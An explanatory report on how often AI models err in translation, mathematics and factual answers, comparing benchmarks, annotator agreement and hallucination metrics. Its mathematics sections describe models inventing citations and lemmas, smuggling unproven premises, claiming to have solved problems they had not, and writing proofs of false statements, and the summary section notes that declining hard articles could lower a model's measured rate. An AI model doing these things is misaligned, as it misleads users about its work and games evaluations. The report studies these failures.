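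In Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania, the top entry scored only 11.5 out of 100. This result may reflect poor translations, unreliable annotation or both. The models have seen little Maasai text, but a human translation in the same comparison also missed the top group, so it evidently scored no better than the machines. The four annotators' scores also barely agreed with one another.

The Maasai error counts are misleading on their own. At 1.4 errors per segment, the Maasai translations look cleaner than the Czech-to-German ones, which had 3.8 errors per segment and a top score of 91.6. One likely explanation is that an annotator can mark an entire garbled paragraph as a single major error.

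### Human translations as a standard of comparison

Kocmi and colleagues sorted the entries for each language pair into clusters, using a statistical test to decide which entries were distinguishable. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top cluster in 14 of 15 pairs, and human translations reached it in only six: English into Egyptian Arabic, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean, and Japanese into Chinese.

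The human translations came from different agencies, hired by different sponsors for each language pair, and their quality varied. In Serbian, the human translation ranked in the fourth cluster. Gemini's results therefore don't mean that it translates better than a good human translator in most languages.

In WMT's MQM annotations from 2022 to 2024, *REBEAL* (2026) found at least one marked error in 18.6% to 86.7% of human-translated segments, depending on the language pair. In 2022 and 2023, the human translation still ranked first in five of six pairs.

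*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-evaluated a sample of the WMT24 translations and found that machine systems were more accurate than the human translation. The original scores, which used the ESA protocol, had put seven of the eight entries in that sample in a single cluster. In some language pairs, human and machine translations are now close enough that the choice of protocol can decide which ranks first.

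An error rate for machine translation is hard to interpret without the rate for human translators from the same annotators. Errors in half of a model's paragraphs would be a worse result if the annotators found almost none in a professional's paragraphs than if they found errors in half of those too.

### How far annotators agree

The WMT25 organisers measured agreement by giving every annotator for a language pair the same control segments and calculating the correlation between their scores. A correlation of 1 means two annotators' scores rise and fall together exactly, while 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.17 for Maasai, 0.23 for Chinese, 0.28 for Japanese, 0.69 for Icelandic and 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic. The English-to-Czech and Czech-to-German evaluations each had a single annotator, so there was no agreement to measure.

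Two annotators can apply different standards and still have a high correlation, which is perfect if one always scores the same number of points lower than the other. Forty annotators working for Microsoft checked the Japanese translations, and five from an Icelandic research institute checked the Icelandic ones, so the fourfold difference in errors per segment between the two languages could come partly from stricter marking. Comparing systems within a language is safer because the same pool of annotators marks them all. The 20-point human lead in Icelandic is therefore better evidence of a weakness in the models than the raw error count.

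The annotators' speed also varied widely, from an average of 23 seconds per segment in Ukrainian to 101 seconds in Italian. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither speed nor the number of marked errors predicted how well annotators agreed, so the faster annotators were not necessarily careless.

Annotators agree less when researchers compare individual errors. Almaghout and colleagues compared independent rounds of MQM annotation on WMT23 translations from English to German and from Chinese to English, and measured agreement with the F1 score. If two people each mark ten errors and five of them match, F1 is 0.5. The human annotators reached 0.51 at most, even though two marks counted as a match if they shared a single character. When matching marks also had to be in the same category, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.18 for grammar errors.

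Annotators agreed even less about which segments were free of errors, with an F1 of 0.10. If two annotators each marked 100 segments as error-free, only about ten segments would be on both lists. Almaghout and colleagues say this is partly because the segments often ran to several paragraphs and people disagree about whether a slight imperfection counts. The share of translations with at least one error is therefore one of the least reliable error rates, though it is perhaps the most natural one to ask for.

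Error counts can also rise when software helps people mark errors or marks them itself. Almaghout and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ESA annotators who received suggestions from an AI system marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 for those who worked unaided. On WMT25 paragraphs, Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET, a model trained to find translation errors, marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while one person marked 0.72. xCOMET also rated many errors as major that people considered minor.

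### The share of grammar errors

ESA annotations can't show how often models make grammar mistakes, because annotators don't record the type of each error. The category field is empty for all 561,481 errors in the WMT26 release.

MQM records error categories, and in the WMT23 data that Almaghout and colleagues used, grammar was the third most frequent, after mistranslation and awkward phrasing. The translations came from 2023 systems and covered only two language pairs, and the annotators rarely agreed on grammar errors. The ranking suggests that grammar was a visible but secondary problem for those systems, though it does not give a current error rate.

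### Collected failures and ordinary text

*HalloMTBench* tested 17 models on 5,435 items and found hallucination rates from 33% to nearly 60%. The items came from cases in which models had already failed, so these rates do not show how often models hallucinate in ordinary use. The benchmark is useful for studying what triggers hallucinations and for comparing models on difficult material.

Suppose a model translates 100,000 ordinary sentences and hallucinates in 1,000 of them, a rate of 1%. Researchers keep only those 1,000 sentences as a benchmark and test a second model on them. The second model also hallucinates in 1% of the original sentences and shares 400 of the first model's failures, so its rate on the benchmark is 40%. That figure measures how much the two models' failures overlap. It would still be 40% if both models hallucinated in 0.1% or 10% of the original sentences, as long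 as they shared the same proportion of failures.

Tencent's team measured errors on a less selective set of 5,000 samples, which it describes as real-world data. The team does not say it chose the samples because models had failed on them. But the set is divided equally among ten subject areas, including medicine, law and sport, so it does not reflect how often people translate each kind of text. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, marked the errors. The table compares the largest versions of Hy-MT2 and its successor, Hy-MT3.

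| Share of samples with | Hy-MT2 | Hy-MT3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mistranslation | 56.0% | 31.8% |
| At least one terminology error | 28.3% | 17.9% |
| An omission or addition | 21.2% | 5.5% |
| A score below 60 out of 100 | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| A perfect score | 25.5% | 40.6% |

The newer model's mistranslation rate of 31.8% is close to the lowest hallucination rate on *HalloMTBench*, but it counts any mistranslation, however slight, in fairly ordinary text, whereas *HalloMTBench* counts hallucinations in text on which models had already failed. The 2.2% of samples with a score below 60 is probably more informative than either rate for someone who wants to know how often a translation is bad enough to be a serious problem.

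The strongest general models had average scores similar to Hy-MT3's 91.3. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 92.1, both with step-by-step reasoning, which Hy-MT3 did not use. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with reasoning scored highest, at 94.2, but it was also one of the two judges, which is a reason for some caution about this result.

The automatic judges were consistent, but they often disagreed with experts. Tencent's team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points when the automatic judges repeated their work. Experts revised the annotators' scores to produce a standard, and the team checked how often each rater agreed with it about which of two translations was better. The automatic judges agreed 59.9% of the time and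 the human annotators 54.7%, where random guessing would agree about half the time.

At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on an earlier Hunyuan model, came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably below the best systems. Hy-MT3's error rates could also be higher or lower if people marked the same 5,000 samples.

Tencent also had people evaluate Hy-MT3 on text from video games. They found terminology errors in 0.08% of its samples, compared with 0.27% for GPT-5.5 and 0.54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the general samples, the automatic judges had found terminology errors in 17.9% of Hy-MT3's translations, more than 200 times the rate for game text. The difference may arise partly because the team had trained the model on game data and the human evaluators used criteria designed for games. It is not obviously due to easier text,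 since the game samples included long passages dense with specialised terms.

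## How often do models get mathematics wrong?

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, gave wrong answers to about 3% of the problems in two American high-school contests. But it solved none of the 68 problems it was given that mathematicians had not solved. Newer models perform better, but GPT-5.5 is a useful example because researchers tested it at nearly every level of difficulty.

Most of the figures in the table come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes MathArena, a platform where researchers in Zurich and Sofia test models on recent contests and research papers. The two FrontierMath figures come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. One appears in its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and the other in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Lean is a programming language for writing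 proofs, with a checker that verifies every step.

| Test | Material | What counts as failure | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | 6 olympiad proofs | Marks lost | 2% |
| AIME and HMMT 2026 | 63 contest problems | Wrong final answer | 3% |
| Kangaroo 2025 | 168 school problems with pictures | Wrong choice | 5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 very hard problems | Wrong or missing final answer | about 25% |
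| ArXivMath | 103 questions from new research papers | Wrong final answer | 26% |
| BrokenArXiv | 87 false statements | Claiming to prove the statement | 28% |
| ArXivLean | 41 theorems from new research papers | No proof that passes the Lean checker | 83% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 open problems | No Lean proof or disproof for $300 | 100% |

Error rates do not rise steadily with difficulty. GPT-5.5 did worse on Kangaroo, a contest for middle-school students, than on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The failures also differ in their consequences. Failing to finish a Lean proof wastes some money, while presenting a proof of a false statement may mislead the reader.

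### Problems with a short answer

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) uses final-answer scoring for contests like AIME. The model being tested puts its answer in a marked box, and a program converts the answer into a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the answer key. A language model separately makes the same comparison, and a person reviews any case where the program and the language model disagree.

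Current error rates for school word problems are hard to find because researchers have largely stopped measuring them. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) described GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as effectively solved, and MathArena does not include it. The nearest recent figures are for Kangaroo problems, which MathArena gives to models as images. GPT-5.5 got 5% of them wrong and Claude Opus 4.6 got 28% wrong. The models often failed when they had to reason about the picture. The MathArena team suggests that models trained mainly on text may put a picture into words where a person would just look at it.

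GPT-5.5's 3% error rate on the harder written contests amounts to about one mistake in a 30-problem AIME paper. A year earlier, Balunovic and colleagues measured an average error rate of 9% for GPT-5 over four such contests. GPT-5 got 5% wrong on AIME, compared with 16% for the top 1% of human participants, and 12% wrong on HMMT, compared with 33%.

MathArena also keeps Apex, a set of 12 contest problems chosen because every model the team tried in August 2025 had failed them. Those models therefore had an error rate of 100%. The best model in *Beyond Benchmarks* got 20% wrong.

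FrontierMath applies final-answer scoring to much harder problems, which mathematicians wrote for the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours. The model can run Python code and submits its answer as a short program. A correct answer scores one point and a wrong or missing answer scores none, so the error rate includes cases where the model reached its time or text limit without answering. After a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, the test has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 harder ones in Tier 4.

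On the revised problems, Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5 got 13% wrong in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12% wrong in Tier 4. The Decoder adds that Claude Opus 4.5 got more than 90% of Tier 4 wrong in early 2026, although some of the drop in errors may come from the corrections to the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that this newer model scored 98% on Tier 4, which means it missed one problem in this small set.

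### From answers to proofs

Final-answer scoring is cheap and consistent, but it gives a good guess the same mark as a proof. Problem 5 of USAMO 2025 shows how far apart the two can be. It asks for every positive integer k such that

[C(n,0)ᵏ + C(n,1)ᵏ + … + C(n,n)ᵏ] / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive integer n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. If n = 2, the expression is (1 + 2ᵏ + 1)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. That one line rules out every odd k. Trying k = 2 and k = 4 with a few more values of n suggests that even values always work, and "all even k" is indeed the right answer. The hard part is to prove that every even k works for every n.

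In proof grading, an expert reads the whole argument and can give partial credit. Petrov and colleagues had 11 models attempt each of the six USAMO 2025 problems four times. The four graders had been on national olympiad teams or reached the last stage of selection. Two of them independently marked each problem out of 7 points, using a scheme the team had written in advance. On Problem 5, no model averaged more than 0.3 points. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then boxed 2 as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards models for producing one boxed answer.

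The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest overall, with 30% of the marks, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 25%, o3 with 22% and o4-mini with 19%. The other seven models scored below 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 75% of the marks here, but got only about 20% of the answers wrong on the four short-answer contests that Balunovic and colleagues used that year.

Some of that gap arose because the problems were harder, since students qualify for USAMO through easier contests such as AIME. But the graders' notes suggest that proof grading also exposed errors that final answers can hide. The models were generally good at algebra and arithmetic. Their most common errors were in logic, and they often called a crucial step trivial or assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue. They claimed to have solved the problem in all but two attempts, both by o3, which conceded that it could not give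 a rigorous solution.

By the following spring, the gap had closed for some models. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 earned 95.2% of the marks and GPT-5.5 earned 98.2%. Three language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every solution because such judges can be biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 74.4%. The gap remained wide for Claude Opus 4.6, which earned 47.0% on USAMO but got 78% of the answers right on MathArena's short-answer problems.

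A score on a proof contest is the share of available points a model earns, so it doesn't show how many of the model's proofs contain a mistake. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on USAMO 2026, losing an average of 2 points out of 42. It could lose 2 points through one proof with a real gap or through two proofs with a minor slip each.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored below 40%, while OpenAI reports that one of its unreleased models earned 35 of the 42 points. In July 2026, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores on that year's problems, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The coding-tool company Cline also gives GPT-5.6 Sol 42 out of 42, in a comparison graded by other language models. The cut-off for a gold medal that year was 29.

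These scores are of little use for predicting whether a model will solve a particular problem outside a contest. An olympiad problem has a proof that a student can find and write down in a few hours, and the contestant knows that such a proof exists.

### Research questions with referees

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from their own unpublished research. It ran an informal trial in February 2026 and its first formal benchmark in May and June. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the formal benchmark, which had ten questions with human proofs of at most eight pages each. The mathematicians who wrote the questions first tried them on several public models, and the benchmark includes only questions that those models failed to solve. The error rates therefore apply to questions somewhat harder than a mathematician's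 everyday ones.

The organisers ran all four systems themselves. One was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more public models many times and have them check and revise one another's work. Two or three experts refereed each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The editors then sorted the solutions as a journal would. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

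| System | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | No solution | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | $117 |
| Princeton Momus | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 22 (56%) failed. Seven of the ten questions had at least one passing solution, but no single system scored 70%, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. Someone who used all four systems would also have had to work out which solutions were correct.

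Even ProofCouncil's own failure rate depends on whether the question it didn't answer is counted. It failed on three of the nine questions it answered (33%), but had no passing solution for four of the ten (40%). Errors in OpenAI's service caused the missing solution, which Abouzaid and colleagues think would plausibly have been flawless. Momus also had technical faults, which its developers say corrupted at least four calls to the model.

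The boundary between minor and major revisions is also a matter of judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro got "four to five" problems right, because some solutions were borderline.

In October 2026, First Proof tested five systems on ten new questions whose human proofs ran to as many as 12 pages. ProofCouncil, now using GPT-6 Astra and other newer models, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, for $36 compared with ProofCouncil's $1,888 (First Proof, 2026). Humanize, a system built on the open model Kimi K3, solved none. Each of the ten questions was solved by at least one system, if faults in citations and writing are ignored.

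The organisers had changed the scoring to discourage wrong answers. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or a solution acknowledged as partial got zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, Anthropic's system, declined five questions and solved three of the other five. It failed on 40% of the questions it attempted but had no correct solution for 70% of all ten. A mathematician who has to read the output may prefer Siege to a system that solves four questions and submits six wrong proofs.

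*From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two rounds into one rate, since both the questions and the scoring changed. ProofCouncil's improvement is still good evidence of progress, because the second-round questions allowed longer proofs and were probably no easier.

### Invented theorems and false proofs

A hallucination in mathematics can be hard to spot because most of the surrounding argument may be sound. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026), sorted the failures that mathematicians had described after First Proof's February trial into four types:

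- The model invents a paper or a lemma (a smaller result used in a larger proof), or credits a real paper with something it does not contain.
- The model states an important claim as if it were common knowledge, with no proof or citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this *premise smuggling*.
- The model solves an easier problem in place of the one in the question. In one case, it replaced the polynomials in the question with better-known relatives.
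- The model completes each part of a construction but never checks that the parts fit together.

In one example of premise smuggling, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee themselves asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two probability measures used in quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The measures are not equivalent, but Gemini answered that they are. It called a false statement about one of them "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and reasoned correctly from there. It gave no citation, so software that looks up references would have found nothing wrong.

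Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by this model. All eight were wrong, and each contained at least one unjustified claim that the argument depended on, but none contained a citation that they could confirm as invented. These counts don't show how common each type of failure is, because the sample is very small, the model was older and weaker than the best ones, and the three questions were chosen as clear cases of the first two types.

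In at least 12 of the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch, the referees found a citation that was wrong, did not support the claim or did not exist. The most blatant case was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to a problem by the geometer Larry Guth. It cited a theorem that does not appear in the earlier Guth paper it named. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, and the solution deduced the result from it in a few lines. In another problem, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the required generality.

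Other errors were much harder to spot, including one that the referees considered hard for a non-expert to find. In a problem about random processes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real result but stated that it held everywhere. The result holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions of probability zero, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem.

A solution can also pass and still contain a false statement. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro credited Michael Sadowsky with constructing a smooth surface that two other mathematicians first constructed in 1977. The referees let the solution pass because the reference was easy to fix. It therefore counts as correct when whole proofs are scored, though scoring each claim would record an error. By October, GPT-6 Astra was citing better than its predecessors, but referees judged the citations adequate in only four of its ten solutions.

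Proofs of false statements are easier to count. For BrokenArXiv, the MathArena team took results from the abstracts of recent papers, made them false, for example by reversing an implication, and asked each model to prove them. A model passed if it responded that the statement was false or that it could not find a proof. A language model graded the responses, which was fairly safe because it had to detect only whether a response claimed to have a proof, not whether the proof was sound.

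GPT-5.5 wrote supposed proofs of 28% of the false statements, compared with 62% for GPT-5.4, 84% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 96% for Claude Opus 4.6. These models are much better at finding true results than at identifying false ones. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions in ArXivMath, which come from the same kind of paper.

The 84% figure is not Gemini's error rate on proofs in general, because every statement in BrokenArXiv is false and the request to prove it implies that it is true. A person who asks for proofs of mostly true statements would see far fewer false proofs. But researchers often don't know whether a conjecture is true and may ask for a proof anyway. Models can also try to prove a false statement when the prompt doesn't imply that it is true. In First Proof's second batch, Momus twice tried to prove the opposite of the correct answer.

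### Open problems and missing denominators

When a company announces that its model has proved an open conjecture, the announcement shows what the model can do but usually not how often it fails. In August 2026, OpenAI published proofs for ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress for at least a decade, and said each had cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them (Willison, 2026). Selection can also affect benchmark results. For some questions in First Proof's February trial, people chose the best of a few attempts for OpenAI to submit.

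For its much larger release in October, OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and published results on 372 of them, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 complete solutions, or 6% of the problems posed. Within four days, three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others repaired. The same release therefore gives a failure rate of about 94% for complete solutions to the problems posed, and a withdrawal rate of 0.8% for the results published. The failure rate matters to anyone hoping to have a particular problem solved, while the withdrawal rate, which may grow as mathematicians work through the papers, matters to anyone reading one of them.

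Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026), ran an AI system on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It resolved nine, leaving 97% unresolved. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The system wrote its proofs in Lean, so a failure meant it produced no proof that Lean's checker accepted.

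Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and some turned out to be easy when someone tried them. For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI asked Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of these problems, to choose the unsolved ones he considered both important and difficult. He chose 68, about a tenth of those still open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt per problem and can use at most $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of mathematics papers. It succeeds if it produces a proof or disproof in Lean that passes the checker.

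In the first results, published on 1 September 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, a failure rate of 97%. Two older OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and two from Anthropic (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) solved none. All the failed attempts ran out of budget before producing a verified proof.

Some of those attempts might have contained a correct idea, but the budget ran out before the model could formalise it. After an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, a separate project to write that proof in Lean needed 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. The 97% therefore combines failures to find a proof with failures to write one in Lean.

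The failure rate also depends on the budget. Epoch AI made further attempts with the same version of GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the setup, and reported them separately from the benchmark score. These attempts solved three more problems. Each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, which is above the benchmark's limit. With five of the 68 problems solved at least once, the failure rate falls to 93%, but the total cost rises from roughly $20,000 to over $220,000. Epoch AI tried most of the unsolved problems two to five times each.

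## Why do hallucination rates run from under 1% to 70%?

The same model's hallucination rate can vary more than a hundredfold from one test to another. The table shows this for GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025. Most of the figures come from OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and apply to the version that reasons step by step before answering. The two rates for summaries come from Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software. "Browsing" means the model could search the web.

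| Task | What the rate counts | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about general concepts, with browsing | Wrong claims | 0.7% |
| Summaries of short news articles | Summaries with unsupported content | 1.4% |
| Biographies, without browsing | Wrong claims | 3.7% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations, with browsing | Wrong claims | 4.5% |
| Typical ChatGPT conversations, with browsing | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |
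| Summaries of longer, harder texts | Summaries with unsupported content | over 10% |
| SimpleQA questions, without browsing | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 40% |
| SimpleQA questions, without browsing | Wrong answers, out of questions not answered correctly | 89% |

The last two rows are based on the same answers. GPT-5 got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, and that 40% is 89% of the 45% it didn't get right.

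Hallucination rates differ between long answers and short questions partly because a model writing a biography can leave out a date it is likely to get wrong, while a quiz question can require that date. The people who write quizzes for testing models also usually look for hard questions.

### Summaries of a supplied text

Vectara gives each model an article and asks for a concise summary that uses only the information in it. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, compares the summary with the article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary as a hallucination if it scores below 0.5. A single detail that the article doesn't support can be enough to put a summary below 0.5, even if the detail is true.

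The first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* used 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories, and based its rates on the 831 that every model summarised. In August 2025, the lowest rates were 0.6% for Ant Group's Finix-S1-32B and 0.7% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The highest was 29.9% for the small open model Falcon 7B.

By then the best models' rates were too close to tell apart, so Vectara replaced the test in late 2025. The new edition has over 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words). About half are complex, such as a reference manual on how a chip's pins set its start-up mode. The lowest rate rose to 3.3%, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, was 13.6%.

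The increase varied widely between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite barely changed, going from 2.9% on the old test to 3.3% on the new one. GPT-5 rose from 1.4%, the open model gpt-oss-120b from 2.4%, and Grok 4 from 4.8%, all to over 10%. Flash-Lite had a higher rate than GPT-5 on the old test's short news stories, but the lowest rate in the table on the new test.

Length probably explains some of the increase. The new instructions limit a summary to 20% of the original's length, which allows 2,000 words for a 10,000-word document. A longer summary contains more claims, so the share of summaries with a hallucination can rise even if the model is no less reliable on each claim. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles and for complex ones.

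Length alone doesn't explain why Flash-Lite did so well. Vectara describes most of the models that did badly as "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. They may do badly because they draw conclusions the article doesn't state, which the new instructions forbid, or because they write longer summaries. On the old test, GPT-5's summaries averaged 96 words and Grok 4's averaged 101, compared with 78 for Flash-Lite's. Vectara's results don't show which explanation is right.

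Models can also decline to summarise an article, and Vectara leaves declined articles out of the hallucination rate. A model could therefore lower its rate by declining the difficult ones. To limit this, Vectara restricts its main ranking to models that summarised at least 95% of the articles.

Changing both the judge and the material can also reorder the models. FaithJudge, another system linked to Vectara, gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, then has it grade new outputs. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 15.9% and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 had one of 9.8%. On Vectara's old leaderboard, GPT-4o had the lower rate, at 1.5% compared with 7.7% for DeepSeek-R1. The tasks differed too, so the reversal can't be attributed to the judge alone.

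A hallucination rate under 1% for summaries comes from tests in which a model is given short news stories to summarize and a particular piece of software checks whether the source supports each summary. It therefore doesn't mean that the model states falsehoods less than 1% of the time.

### Answers from memory

AA-Omniscience gives models no source text, and its hallucination rate leaves fully correct answers out of the denominator. Jackson and colleagues also designed an overall score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A declined question counts as zero in this score.

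Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the current edition, 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model must answer about 22% of the questions wrongly. It declines or answers partly correctly on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it doesn't answer correctly, which is 22 divided by 32, or roughly 70%.

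Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Its accuracy follows from those two figures. If a is accuracy, h is the hallucination rate and s is the net score, all written as fractions, the share of wrong answers is h(1 − a), so

s = a − h(1 − a), and therefore a = (s + h) / (1 + h).

For Carbon, this gives an accuracy of about 59%. The next table compares the two models on 1,000 questions, using rounded figures.

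| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 586 | 46 | 368 | 11% |

Fable gives 94 more right answers than Carbon and 174 more wrong ones. Carbon is therefore more useful if a wrong answer does more than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. Fable may be better for someone who checks every answer anyway.

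Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It is not among the top three models by net score, so its score is at most 46, the score of third-placed Fable. By the same formula, its accuracy is at most about 48%. Argon makes very few false statements in this test, but it fails to give a fully correct answer to at least half of the questions.

These figures come from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. The change lowered most models' net scores, although the models were the same, but it should have affected hallucination rates much less. The hypothetical model from earlier answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and 240 wrongly. If the new edition drops 200 questions that it got right, its accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5% and its net score from 46 to 32.5, but its hallucination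 rate stays at 80%. Dropping easy questions therefore can't by itself explain a large fall in a strong model's hallucination rate.

When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero, giving barely more right answers than wrong ones. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. A year later, a Claude model leads on accuracy but has a hallucination rate of roughly 70%, so a developer's reputation for caution does not reliably predict how cautious its next model will be.

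Anthropic has found a similar pattern in its own testing. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, hugobowne's unofficial web version of an Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of a set of hard questions and unsure on 12.9%. If the remaining 27% were all wrong, they made up about 68% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

### Claims in long answers

OpenAI checked GPT-5's long answers claim by claim, using prompts from two public benchmarks, LongFact and FActScore. LongFact's prompts cover concepts and specific people, places and things, and FActScore's are requests for biographies. An older OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer, then used a browser to check them in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure.

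When GPT-5 could search the web, between 0.7% and 1.0% of its claims were wrong, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without search, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4% for the two LongFact sets and 3.7% for biographies, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. Web access therefore made the most difference for facts about individual people, which may appear only a few times in a model's training data.

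OpenAI also tests its models on prompts that represent ordinary ChatGPT use. For this test, its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports the share of claims with a factual error and the share of responses with at least one major factual error. The news site Aigazine gives the figures from the December report, and the August figures come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

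| Model | Published | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | December 2025 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2's two rates differ by a factor of seven, mainly because, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* points out, most responses contain many claims. If errors were independent and equally likely in every claim, the number of claims per response, n, would satisfy

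1 − (1 − 0.008)ⁿ = 0.058,

which gives n ≈ 7.4. The real average can't be much lower than that, even if errors are not independent. In 1,000 responses, 58 contain a major error, so there must be at least 58 wrong claims. If those are 0.8% of all claims, there are at least 7,250 claims, or about seven per response.

The average number of claims per response could easily be higher. In the GPT-5 report, OpenAI counted both major and minor errors in the claim rate but only major ones in the response rate. If it did the same for GPT-5.2 and half of the wrong claims were minor, the average would be about 15, or higher if major errors tended to occur in the same responses.

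The August figures show how large these effects can be. GPT-5 averaged 7.2 correct claims per response, so 1,000 responses would have contained about 7,200 correct claims and 340 wrong ones. If the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% had a major error, so most of the wrong claims must have been minor or concentrated in a few responses.

OpenAI's August and December figures for GPT-5 are hard to reconcile. The model's rate of wrong claims fell by three-quarters, while its rate of responses with a major error rose by half. If responses had stayed the same length, 1,000 of them in December would contain about 83 wrong claims and 73 would have a major error, so nearly every wrong claim would have to be major and in a different response. More likely, OpenAI changed the prompts, the grading or the model's settings, or the responses became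 much longer. OpenAI notes that it compares the latest versions of older models, so their results may differ from those published at launch. GPT-5.2's 0.8% should therefore be compared with the other December figures, not with the 4.5% from August.

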